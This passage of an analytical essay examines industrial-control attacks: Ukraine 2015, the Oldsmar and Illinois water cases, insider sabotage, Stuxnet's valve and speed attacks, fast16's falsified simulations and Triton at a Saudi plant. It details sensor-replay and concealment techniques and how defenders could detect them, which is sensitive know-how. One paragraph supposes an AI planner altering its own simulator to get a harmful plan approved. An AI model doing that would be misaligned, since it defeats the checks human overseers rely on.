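No one has shown that the attackers who cut power in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 had any such history with their targets. They had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity distribution companies and had obtained staff credentials. That day, they connected remotely, took control of operators' workstations and used the companies' control software to open circuit breakers at substations. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not stop it. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers had disabled equipment that the companies needed to close the breakers remotely, so crews drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand over several hours.

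The breakers opened because the commands were valid. Control networks usually grant trust based on location rather than identity. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues, 2021) describes a layered model that follows this practice. Equipment close to the physical process gets more trust than an office computer, partly because fewer people can reach it. Anyone who controls the operator's console therefore has the operator's authority, even without the employer's permission.

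Knowledge of a plant is harder to steal than access to it. Travnichek already knew which screens ran the plant, whereas the intruders in Ukraine had to spend months learning the companies' systems. Once they had, they could operate the breakers even though they had no legitimate connection to the companies.

### Oldsmar and the Illinois pump

The 2021 incident at Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been an attack, although it often appears in lists of attacks like these. The original account is an official *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*, which does not name the town. According to the notice, unidentified people entered a water plant's SCADA system twice on 5 February, about five hours apart, and changed the dose of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical. Staff noticed immediately and corrected the dose before the software raised an alarm, so the treatment process was unaffected.

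Control Global later attributed the Oldsmar incident to operator error and said that the county sheriff had announced it as an attack without detailed verification. It acknowledged that it was unclear how an operator's error had come to the sheriff's attention. This is trade-press commentary, not an investigator's report, but the official notice did not identify an intruder either. Until an intruder is identified, Oldsmar is best left out of any count of attacks. Even if the original account is right, the incident mostly shows that an intruder can achieve little while an attentive operator has a screen that accurately shows what is happening.

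A better-documented false alarm occurred at an Illinois water plant in 2011. Newspapers reported a cyberattack after a pump kept turning on and off until it burned out and the logs seemed to show connections from abroad. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (Hassanzadeh, Rasekh and colleagues, 2020) recounts that federal investigators concluded there had been no attack. The pump had malfunctioned several times before, and a contractor with authorised remote access had connected while on a personal trip to Russia. That connection was mistaken for an attack, whereas the hostile login at Post Rock had looked routine.

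### How many attackers are insiders

The same review comes closest to a count of insider attacks. Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for malicious incidents in the water sector up to May 2019 and kept the 15 for which they found detailed and verified information. One is the Illinois false alarm. They attribute five of the other 14 to insiders and seven to outsiders, and leave two unattributed. Insiders therefore account for 36 per cent of the 14, or half if both of the unknown attackers were insiders.

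Two of the five have little to do with running a plant. A former finance chief took emails and documents from a Florida wastewater district, and a call-centre worker in Mumbai helped steal refunds from a British water company's customers. By the review's classification, ten of the 14 incidents reached control equipment, and insiders caused three of those: Maroochy, a Californian irrigation canal in 2007, and a network of smart water meters serving five utilities. Like most people who write about these cases, Hassanzadeh and colleagues count former workers as insiders. They describe the canal attacker as a former electrical supervisor in one passage and as reportedly an active employee in another.

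A larger problem is that many cases are missing. In 2015, 25 American water utilities reported cybersecurity incidents to the federal government, but the review contains no incident from that year. Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that many incidents go undetected, and that victims hide others to protect their reputation and revenue. The Post Rock attack is also missing. It took place two months before the review's cut-off date, but prosecutors did not charge Travnichek until 2021. Adding that case would raise the insider share from five in 14 to six in 15.

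Such delays are normal:

| Case | From leaving the job to the attack | From the attack to the indictment |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Energy Resources | Within weeks | About 9 months |
| Georgia-Pacific | A few hours | About 16 months |
| Post Rock | Two to three months | 2 years |
| Discovery Bay | 5 weeks | Nearly 2½ years |
| Stoughton | Still employed | About 16 months |

The published cases may overstate or understate the share of insiders. They may overstate it because a former employee is relatively easy to identify: the employer knows who had the password and who left on bad terms, and the connection may be traced to a house nearby. A foreign intruder is harder to name and much harder to bring to court. But insider cases may also go unpublished, because a company can dismiss a saboteur quietly, and damage done by someone with a right to be there can pass for a fault or a mistake. The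 review's 36 per cent therefore describes the cases that became public, not the whole sector. It also can't show how likely any one insider is to attack, since nobody has counted the people who held the same access and did no harm.

The court cases are also biased towards conspicuous attacks. Travnichek stopped a plant, Gallo deleted its monitoring software, and Johnson attacked the mill repeatedly for two weeks. None of them is known to have shown colleagues normal readings while slowly changing the process. Perhaps few insiders try that, or perhaps the ones who do are never caught. The smart-meter case gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. A radio engineer fired by the meters' manufacturer got into the network with a default password, and investigators traced several intrusions to his home. The utilities suspected him of earlier intrusions too, but nobody had recorded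 logins at the time, so the investigators could not link the earlier anomalies to him.

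## Stuxnet: what the recovered code did to machines and to operators' displays

Stuxnet was designed to slowly damage the gas centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while operators saw normal readings. Analysts have recovered much of its code. The Belarusian anti-virus company VirusBlokAda reported the malware in June 2010. David Sanger of the New York Times later attributed it to the United States and Israel, based on interviews with American officials.

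The code contains two separate attacks. An early version, Stuxnet 0.5, moved valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The 2009 and 2010 versions, known as 1.x, changed how fast the centrifuges spun. Most of the technical knowledge comes from the security company Symantec, which published the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), and from the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, especially his *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). Symantec and Langner agree on most of the mechanism, but some of their disagreements matter to anyone defending a plant.

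### The cascade and its protection system

A gas centrifuge is a tall, thin rotor spinning inside a casing. The spinning pushes the heavier kind of uranium in uranium hexafluoride gas slightly further outwards than the lighter kind that reactors and bombs need. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many into a cascade. At Natanz a cascade had 164 machines in 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, which had the most machines, 24. The enriched gas (the product) passed from stage to stage towards one end and the depleted gas (the tails) towards the other.

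Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an old European design that broke often. A crashing rotor releases a pulse of hot gas that can destroy other machines along the pipes, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), a report from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group that follows nuclear programmes. Each centrifuge therefore had a vibration sensor and a fast valve on each of its feed, product and tails pipes. When a machine began to shake, the protection system shut its valves and the rest of the cascade kept running. Operators saw a running centrifuge as a green dot and an isolated one as a grey dot. Langner found two grey dots in an official photograph of President Ahmadinejad visiting the control room in 2008.

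Isolating several machines in one stage raised the pressure there, so Iran gave every stage an exhaust valve. When the pressure went above a setpoint, a small pressure controller opened the valve and let gas out into a dump system. The pressure controllers did much the same job as the float switch in the pumping station, but they were digital devices with a data link to the main controller, so software could interfere with them.

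That main controller, the target of the valve attack, was a Siemens S7-417, which handled the protection system for up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The speed attack targeted a smaller model, the S7-315, which ran the motors.

### The valve attack

Someone submitted a copy of Stuxnet 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody identified it for about five years. It spread only through project files for Step 7, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers, so it reached new computers when people exchanged these files during their normal work.

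*Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013), also from Symantec, gives the fullest account of what it did next. On the controller, the malicious code sat between the plant's own program and the electrical signals to and from the equipment. Most of the time it passed the signals through unchanged while it waited for the plant to run steadily. Valves had to have stopped moving, most pressures had to be in their expected range, and every cascade had to have run for at least three days or be shut down. In addition, either one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days or all of them together for more than 297.

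When these conditions held, the code recorded the sensor inputs once a second for 21 seconds and then replayed the recording in a loop. The replay fooled both the operators and the plant's legitimate program, which kept making decisions from old data while the code discarded its commands. The screens and any software alarms depended on the same false inputs.

The code then shut the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges. It isolated every machine in the two stages at each end of the cascade and most of those in between, but none in the feed stage, so gas kept coming in and had few ways out. The code waited until the pressure near the feed stage exceeded five times the expected value or about two hours had passed. ISIS estimates that the gas pressure at the wall of a spinning rotor is normally 20 to 30 torr, and that the gas turns solid at about 130 torr. Five times the normal pressure is 100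 to 150 torr, so the attackers were aiming for roughly the point where solid uranium compounds would start to build up on the rotor and throw it off balance.

Stuxnet 0.5 did its damage through valves that Iran had installed to limit damage. It was written to take over a protection system completely, after which no part of that system that depended on the controller could have stopped the attack. In the Maroochy and American cases, no attacker is known to have reprogrammed a protection system.

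Langner disagrees with McDonald and colleagues about the exhaust valves. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the code kept them shut by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that each pressure controller read any pressure as normal. McDonald and colleagues describe replayed pressure values but no recalibration. In their account, the code opened almost all of a set of 25 auxiliary valves towards the end of the attack and held everything in place for about seven minutes. ISIS believes that most of these valves led to the dump system, in which case the gas would have drained out of the cascade. Both accounts could be right if the exhaust valves were shut while the pressure rose and open afterwards. They also differ on what ended the attack. Langner thinks the code probably monitored the vibration sensors, whereas McDonald and colleagues found limits on pressure and time.

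Each version would have left different evidence for a defender. If Langner is right, a defender could have exposed the attack by comparing the pressure controllers' calibration settings with a stored copy, or by fitting a gauge that the controllers could not adjust. If McDonald and colleagues are right, uranium should have collected in the dump tanks. Comparing the weight of uranium that went into the cascade with the weight of the product and tails that came out would then have shown a loss despite the replayed sensor readings, as long as the scales were not read through the same controller.

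### The speed attack

Stuxnet 1.x spread much more aggressively, through USB sticks and local networks, and by late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. Almost none of these infections caused physical damage. The code looked for an S7-315 connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. A frequency converter supplies a motor with alternating current, whose frequency sets the motor's speed.

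The code then counted normal readings from the converters, up to 60 a minute. The counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104, which takes 12.8 days at the full rate. Two hours after it reached that number, the code set the converters to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes, then let normal operation resume. The counter restarted from zero, so the next wait lasted 26.6 days. The second attack took 50 minutes and set the frequency to 2 Hz, then to 1,064 Hz. The two kinds of attack then alternated, about 27 days apart.

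Multiplying the frequency by 60 gives the speed in revolutions per minute.

| | Frequency (Hz) | Speed (rpm) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed according to A. Q. Khan, who supplied the design | 1,050 | 63,000 |
| Nominal speed in the code | 1,064 | 63,840 |
| Speed at which Iran often ran the machines | 1,007 | 60,420 |
| High-speed attack | 1,410 | 84,600 |
| Estimated limit of the IR-1 rotor | 1,400–1,432 | 84,000–85,920 |
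| Low-speed attack | 2 | 120 |

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), another ISIS study, gives the figures for Iran's usual speed and the rotor's limit. The high speed is about a third above normal, but the force pulling a rotor apart grows with the square of its speed, so that force rises by about 80 per cent. Slowing down is also dangerous, because the IR-1 runs above several critical speeds at which it vibrates, and it has to pass through them on the way down and again on the way up.

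The rotors may never have reached the speeds in the commands. Albright and colleagues suspect that 15 minutes was too short to reach 1,410 Hz, although the speed could still have been high enough to destroy the machines. In the low-speed attack, they think the frequency may have fallen by less than 200 Hz, under a fifth of its normal value, before the attack ended. Langner describes the rotors as almost stopping, and argues that staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection. The smaller drop would have been much harder to hear.

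Every command was correctly formed and came from the converters' usual controller, so authentication on that network would not have helped. According to Albright and colleagues, the commands also switched off the converters' own warnings and safety controls.

The attackers expected the controllers to be cut off from the internet, so they built the whole sequence into the code, which could run without a connection to them. Langner concludes that they also had no way to remove the code from an infected controller. In August 2010, Iran blocked the servers they used to monitor and update Stuxnet, and they lost whatever influence they still had.

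### What operators could see during the speed attack

According to Symantec, the code recorded the normal frequencies and played them back to WinCC, the Siemens monitoring software, during the sabotage. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet and insists that only the valve attack used replay. In the speed attack, he says, the code suspended the controller's legitimate program, which normally copied each new speed to the part of the controller's memory that the monitoring software read. The last normal speed therefore stayed there. Since centrifuges are supposed to run at constant speed, an unchanging reading looked right.

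The two accounts are closer than Langner suggests, because Symantec also found that the code halted the legitimate program. Symantec describes playback by altered software on the Windows computer, while Langner's explanation concerns the controller. The code could have done both, though stale values in the controller's memory would have made the playback largely unnecessary. Perhaps nobody at Natanz was watching speeds on a WinCC screen. Langner could not find such a screen in any footage of the control rooms, although there may have been some elsewhere.

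Whether a defender could have found the true speeds by reading the controller from a second, clean computer depends on where the display went wrong. If the false speeds came only from the Windows computer, the clean computer would have shown the true ones. If the controller's memory was stale, both computers would have shown the same wrong speeds. A counter that the legitimate program raised on every cycle would have revealed the attack by stopping when the program stopped. A separate speed sensor or power meter on the motors, wired to its own display, would have revealed the attack in either case.

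The counter would not have exposed the valve attack, in which the legitimate program never stopped. There the weakness was the loop itself. Real pressure readings fluctuate slightly, and these fluctuations would have repeated exactly, almost three times a minute. They would have been easiest to spot on a graph, but Natanz's screens showed pressures as numbers. (Control theorists have since worked out more reliable tests for replay.)

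Popular accounts usually merge the two attacks. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes centrifuges shaking themselves apart as their speed changed while operators watched sensor recordings made weeks earlier. This description is closer to Symantec's account than to Langner's, and it does not mention that the point is disputed. The difference matters in practice because a plant that prepares only for replayed recordings could miss a display that has merely stopped updating.

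### Hiding from the engineers

An engineer who suspected the controller would normally have connected a workstation and read the program back. Stuxnet was designed to interfere with this check by replacing the part of the Siemens software that carries messages between workstation and controller. The replacement passed calls to 93 of the 109 functions straight through to the original and intercepted calls to the other 16.

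When an engineer requested a section of the controller's program that Stuxnet had altered, the workstation displayed a clean copy. When the engineer listed everything on the controller, Stuxnet's own sections were missing from the list. If the engineer sent the controller a new version of one of the main infected sections, Stuxnet infected it on the way. So even an engineer who compared the controller with the approved program would have found no difference, and reinstalling the program from the same workstation would have put the infection back.

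The concealment worked only on infected computers. Engineers could have used a clean computer to read the controller's code and compared it with a copy kept elsewhere. Langner says a simple search for the renamed original file would have exposed an infected workstation. An infected WinCC computer also sent the controllers unusual requests every five seconds, and he says no control-systems specialist analysing the traffic could have missed them. As far as he could learn, Iran's computer emergency response team ran no such tests in 2010.

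The speed attack also blocked a routine that the S7-315 ran every tenth of a second. Engineers use this routine for anything that needs a quick reaction. Symantec warned that if it handled emergency shutdown at Natanz, operators could not have stopped the machines safely even after realising something was wrong. Nobody outside Iran seems to know what the routine contained. But the S7-315 ran only the motors, and the protection system was on other controllers. ISIS's *Stuxnet worm targets automated systems for frequency converters* (2010) reports that Symantec found no code that would have stopped operators from emptying the centrifuges of gas. Langner found no attempt to disable the protection system during the speed attack. So the speed attack probably removed one layer of protection but left the more important one working. Operators' screens would have accurately shown more and more grey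 dots without showing the cause.

### Damage that looked like wear

Langner argued at the end of 2010 that the attackers wanted gradual damage rather than a single crash. In his later analysis, he wrote that if the valve attack had continued, the gas would have solidified and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. Iranian engineers would then have examined the wreckage and found the cause fairly easily. Instead, the code monitored the pressure closely and stopped the attack before that point. Langner infers that the aim was to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack.

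Routine centrifuge failures at Natanz made such damage easier to hide. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the plant, told ISIS that up to ten per cent of the machines failed in a normal year. At that rate, a cascade loses a centrifuge about every three weeks, and a few extra failures would look like poor workmanship. Langner also argues that sudden destruction would have gained the attackers little. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock. He estimates that wrecking all the running machines would have delayed the programme by no more than two years, about the same delay he credits to Stuxnet. Slow damage, he argues, also made the engineers doubt their own competence. He estimates that hiding the attack accounted for well over half of Stuxnet's development cost, but he does not show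 how he reached that figure.

The argument is strongest for the valve attack, which has an elaborate stopping rule, but even that attack might have done conspicuous damage. ISIS calculates that one run could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges, or 18 per cent of a cascade, within hours. Normal breakage would take nearly two years to destroy that many. The loss might still have gone unnoticed in 2007, when Natanz was new and up to 20 per cent of its centrifuges were crashing.

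The speed attack fits the argument less well, since it aimed for a speed close to the rotor's breaking point. ISIS thinks the attackers changed methods to destroy more machines, and that the speed attack wrecked most of the centrifuges in the cascades it reached. Langner also considers it a cruder attack and thinks the attackers cared less about being discovered. But it ran for less than an hour a month and alternated between two ways of breaking a rotor, which would have made a common cause harder to find. The attackers may have wanted more destruction and still preferred that Iran blame the machines.

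### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from Albright and colleagues, who concluded that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, presumably because they had broken. Their evidence is IAEA inspection reports. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in module A26 of the plant were enriching uranium, and by November only six were. In February 2010 inspectors reported that 11 of the module's cascades, containing 1,804 centrifuges, had been disconnected.

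The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. At a failure rate of ten per cent a year, it should have lost about 220 every three months, but it lost 1,000 in a few months. Stuxnet is a reasonable explanation, and the dates fit. Albright and colleagues also considered whether Iran had made or assembled the centrifuges in this module badly. They thought this unlikely, because it would not explain why the machines had run for months before failing, but they did not rule it out. The Stuxnet explanation is also uncertain because neither ISIS nor the IAEA knew whether the plant used the makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet checked for. If it did not, the speed attack would never have started.

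The match between Stuxnet's code and the number of centrifuges replaced at Natanz is weak evidence that the malware damaged them. Langner's *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) pointed out that part of the code was organised as six groups of 164, or 984 centrifuges, almost exactly the number ISIS thought had been replaced. But those data belong to the valve attack, and by 2013 Langner had concluded that the later versions carried that attack's code without running it. Groups of six cascades at Natanz also shared feed and withdrawal stations, so a fault in one group could have produced the same number without any malware.

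In November 2010, President Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that staff had found the virus before it could do harm. Both had reasons to play down the damage. That month Iran stopped enriching uranium at the plant for up to a week. ISIS (2010) speculated that Stuxnet had caused the halt, but Iran could equally have stopped in order to remove it, and gave no reason.

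The replacement of centrifuges also does not show that Iran lost production, because its output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, the months when the machines supposedly broke. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she explains that it led Iran to guard its plants better while the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered a serious setback. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won’t Work. Here’s Why* adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 to 8,271 kilograms between 2008 and 2013.

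These figures rule out crippling damage but not a delay. Barzashka herself accepts that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues found that in 2010 Iran was using more gas for each kilogram of enriched uranium, a sign that the cascades were working inefficiently, but they could not determine why. The evidence seems to support little beyond the conclusion of a follow-up assessment quoted by the newspaper Dawn, which was that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 but not the build-up of enriched uranium.

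Even less is known about the damage from the valve attack. ISIS noticed that during most of 2007, and again from late 2008, the plant used more gas than its output of enriched uranium could account for. Some of the missing gas may have gone into the dump system during attacks. Inspectors found several tonnes of enriched uranium in the dump tanks, but Iran's ordinary centrifuge problems could explain much of that. The material balance that could have warned the operators was therefore too noisy to establish, even afterwards, how much damage the attack did.

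### What the code can settle

In an article comparing his findings with Symantec's, Langner (2011) called what he could read in the code "hard fact", but he did not know whether the valve attack had ever run at Natanz or whether the objects that inspectors' cameras recorded leaving the plant were broken centrifuges.

The code is very good evidence of the intended target. Stuxnet 0.5 searched for equipment labels that matched the module names at Natanz, and it contained the exact number of centrifuges in each of the 15 stages. The code also shows the sequence of commands the attackers meant to send, and someone with the same type of controller can test whether those commands work.

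Analysts have had to revise their readings of the code. In *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* (2011), Symantec said that the attackers had disabled the valve attack and that it could not be certain of the attack's purpose, because it had only an incomplete version. From that version it put the active phase at seven minutes, but the complete copy it analysed two years later could run for about two hours. Langner first assumed that the two attacks ran together, then that the simple speed attack came first, but both assumptions were wrong. Symantec knows of further versions that nobody has recovered, so the present account may change again.

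Analysts also cannot tell from the code who helped from inside. The attackers knew how the valves, sensors and motors at Natanz were arranged, including details of the control equipment that Iran had never let the IAEA examine. Langner believes they must also have tested the attack on a working cascade filled with real gas. Symantec suggests, in a scenario it labels as speculation, that an insider may have stolen the design documents or earlier malware may have copied them.

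It is just as unclear who carried Stuxnet into the plant. Each copy of the 1.x versions recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Langner thinks contractors unknowingly brought it in on their laptops and USB sticks. This is plausible, although the records would look the same if one of them had known. If he is right, people authorised to be there gave Stuxnet its trusted position by doing their normal work.

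## Malware aimed at engineering calculations and safety controllers: fast16 and Triton

Two pieces of malware, fast16 and Triton, targeted safeguards against errors and failures. fast16, which dates from 2005, falsified engineering simulations and could spread to the other computers on a site, where an engineer who doubted a result might run the calculation again. Triton, which investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was designed to reprogram the controllers of the separate safety system that should shut the process down if the ordinary controls fail.

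### How fast16 falsified a simulation

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the US security company SentinelOne, published the first public description, *fast16*, in April 2026. Someone had uploaded part of the malware to a public scanning service nearly ten years earlier, but only one of the service's scanners flagged it, with limited confidence. SentinelLABS found the malware while looking for early malware that used a particular scripting language. A file path left inside an ordinary-looking Windows program led the researchers to a second file, fast16.sys.

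That file is a driver that ran inside the operating system, between the disk and the programs that read from it. When someone opened a program, the driver compared its code with 101 patterns and altered the matching parts as they loaded into memory. The copy on the disk did not change, so an engineer who examined it on a clean computer would have found nothing wrong. Most of the patterns served to redirect the program. The sabotage was a block of arithmetic that rescaled some of the program's numbers.

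A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) explained which numbers the malware altered and confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial programs that simulate crashes, explosions and materials under extreme loads. In LS-DYNA, the malicious code first checked that the user was simulating a high explosive, then waited until a quantity in the simulation had reached five times its starting value. It interfered only when the simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it can reach 30 only in an implosion device, a nuclear weapon that uses explosives to compress its core.

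Above that density, the code lowered the calculated pressure along a straight line that would reach 1 per cent of the true value at a density of 60. For a density ρ between 30 and 60,

reported pressure = true pressure × [1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30)/30].

When Symantec ran a test up to a density of 33, the reported pressure at that density was about 10 per cent too low. Pressure makes the metal resist further squeezing, so the simulated metal compresses too easily.

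The conditions also made the malware harder to discover. Engineers often test simulation software on a small problem with a known answer. An infected computer would probably have solved it correctly, because the tampering started only in full-scale simulations of explosions.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) had analysed the same arithmetic in the days after SentinelLABS's report, without knowing what the target was simulating. It found the fivefold wait and the straight line, but could not assign a unit to the constants, which included 19, 48 and 60. Symantec's explanation fits them well, since 48 and 60 are among the densities it lists and 19 is close to the normal density of uranium. Reversemode had guessed that the aim was to make a material look stronger than it was, roughly the opposite of what Symantec's test showed. The two analyses agree on the mechanism,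 which makes it the best-established part of the case.

### A second computer with the same infection

fast16 copied itself through shared folders to other Windows computers on the local network. SentinelLABS says it relied on weak administrator passwords, while Symantec says it used the rights of whoever was logged in. It refused to spread if it found any of 18 security products, and it ignored computers outside the local network. Unlike Stuxnet's later versions, it was designed to stay on one site.

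SentinelLABS infers that the attackers wanted to keep engineers from catching the false result by repeating the calculation on a second computer. A clean computer would have exposed the error, but an infected one could reproduce it. The code is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The attackers may simply not have known which computer ran the simulations, and let the malware find it. An engineer relying on a second computer faced the same danger in either case.

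Two infected computers would not always have given the same result, however. Symantec sorts the patterns into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, and the size of the reduction varied between groups. If the straight-line rule holds throughout, the pressure reported at a density of 33 would be 6 to 27 per cent too low, depending on the version. Computers running the same version could therefore have produced the same wrong answer. Comparing an old version with a new one, or one program with the other, might have shown a discrepancy, though both results would have been wrong.

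Symantec also thinks an expert might have noticed something on a single computer, because the code changed one output and left related ones alone. It has only what it calls anecdotal evidence that somebody did notice. One group of patterns, for an older version of the software, seems to have been added after a group for a newer version. Perhaps the users distrusted their results and went back to the old version, and the attackers then targeted that version too. This assumes that the attackers added the groups in order.

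A computer that had never joined the site's network would have been a better check. So would a physical experiment, although laboratories cannot routinely reproduce the inside of an imploding weapon. Scientists rely most on simulation where measurement is hardest, which is also where false results are hardest to catch.

### Makers, targets and the dissent from Antiy

The main evidence that fast16 is American comes from a leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including a list of drivers that its operators might find on a target's computer. Operators could use the list to check which drivers were friendly and when to withdraw. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

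The entry shows that the NSA knew about fast16 and didn't want its own operators to worry about it, which would make sense if the malware belonged to the United States or an ally. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks it is probably American and says it was deployed against Iran. SecurityWeek reports that it was used in an attack in 2005, but that is only when the files were compiled, according to their timestamps. The link to Iran comes from public reports that Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA in research relevant to nuclear weapons. None of these analyses identifies a site where fast16 ran, so its effect on any weapons programme is unknown. Symantec judges from the malware's design that it "would likely have delayed and disrupted" the building of a weapon.

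The list of target programs has also changed. SentinelLABS ran the patterns against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA, PKPM (a Chinese building-design program) and MOHID (a program for modelling water flow). A match shows only that a program contains similar sequences of instructions. Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN. It does not mention PKPM or MOHID, but it allows that some patterns may belong to other programs.

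Within days of SentinelOne's announcement, the Chinese security company Antiy published *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which praises the technical work but objects to the claim that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years. That figure is measured from when fast16 was built to when Stuxnet was discovered. Antiy puts Stuxnet's first known attack in 2008 and says preparations for it had begun by 2005. Antiy's objection is correct. Symantec puts the gap at about two years, which fits the November 2007 copy of Stuxnet 0.5.

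Antiy's other main objection is that the timing of the announcement served American "psychological warfare" in the Middle East. Nothing in the code can confirm or refute this claim. Even if it were true, it would not undermine the account of how fast16 worked, because Symantec and Reversemode examined the code for themselves.

Antiy also took the list of PKPM, LS-DYNA and MOHID as evidence of a plan to weaken buildings, dams and water management. Symantec's later findings count against this interpretation, because the pressure tampering Symantec describes would never start in a simulation of an apartment block. Antiy also wrote that the errors often lay beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, whereas Symantec found reductions large enough to change the first digit.

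### Harm without a command

fast16 did not need to send a command to any machine. It had detailed knowledge of the calculation and influence over what engineers saw, and they would have done the rest by building what the false result recommended. Antiy points out that if a structure designed this way failed years later, investigators would first suspect the designer, the materials or the construction work. Nobody has linked a real failure to fast16, but the reasoning is sound. Maroochy's engineers also spent weeks blaming the installation, and their faults were happening in front of them.

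Tampering with calculations remains a risk under the official guidance that keeps large language models mostly on a plant's business network. A model there cannot command equipment, but if it is corrupted it can still give a wrong number to an engineer who can. Simulators that test an AI planner's proposals are also calculation software and are exposed in a similar way. A planner that could alter its own simulator could get a harmful plan approved.

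### How intruders reached the safety controllers

The safety controllers at the Saudi plant were Schneider Electric Triconex devices, which would shut the process down if their own measurements crossed a limit. They protected burners and sulphur recovery equipment, where a malfunction could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

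A US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the charges in March 2022. The indictment does not name the plant. E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* identifies it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea, and Hart Energy reports that the British government said the refinery was in Saudi Arabia. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020) names Saudi Aramco as the victim, but only in a short entry in a survey, so Petro Rabigh is better supported.

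According to Dark Reading's summary of the indictment, Gladkikh got into the company's office network in May 2017. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier break-in, based on the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the attack. Mandiant found that the intruders had been on that network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. Both accounts may be right if others broke in before Gladkikh.

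From the office network, the intruders reached the historian, a server that stores the plant's past readings, and studied log data from the safety controllers. They then used the historian and stolen credentials to get into an engineering workstation that was connected to those controllers. There they installed Triton, disguised as a program for reviewing the controllers' logs. The disguise was good enough that Schneider's own technicians first took the code for everyday plant software, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers*. (Trisis is another name for Triton.)

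The blog samvartaka (2018) cites a report by FireEye, then Mandiant's owner, that the attacker had also gained access to the plant's ordinary control system. This may be the most worrying detail of the case, because someone with access to both systems could create a dangerous condition through the control system and prevent the safety system from responding. None of the accounts reports that the intruders tried to disturb the process.

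The controllers had one defence that no remote intruder could change, a physical key switch on the front panel. According to Schneider's advisory, quoted in Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia*, the malware required the switch to be in the "Program" position. (The headline reflects an early theory; the US government later attributed Triton to the Russian institute.) Dark Reading reports that the indictment alleges the intruders found some controllers protected by the key and others left in program mode, and installed Triton on one of the latter.

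According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the security company Dragos also reported that the switch was in program mode and that the plant had connected the safety system to the operations network against recommended practice. Only the podcast Darknet Diaries gives a number, six controllers. Its host guesses that staff left the switch that way out of laziness, because changing it meant a ten-minute walk from the control room. The switch was a suitable safeguard, but the plant did not use it on at least some of the controllers.

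### Two shutdowns

In June 2017 the intruders installed an early version of Triton on one controller, and within minutes the safety system began an emergency shutdown. The specialists who supported the safety system did not recognise an attack, according to Jeffries and colleagues, and the intruders kept their access.

They returned with a version written for the exact model of controller, and within hours it had copied itself to other controllers. At 7.43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, an extract from an E&E News investigation.

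The extract calls the shutdown a last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and an explosion. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) instead attributes it to bugs in Triton that caused an anomaly. Several controllers detected the anomaly, and the plant went into a safe state. This explanation fits the evidence better. The engineers probably saw nothing unusual because nothing was wrong with the process, whereas operators at Natanz saw normal readings while the process was in danger.

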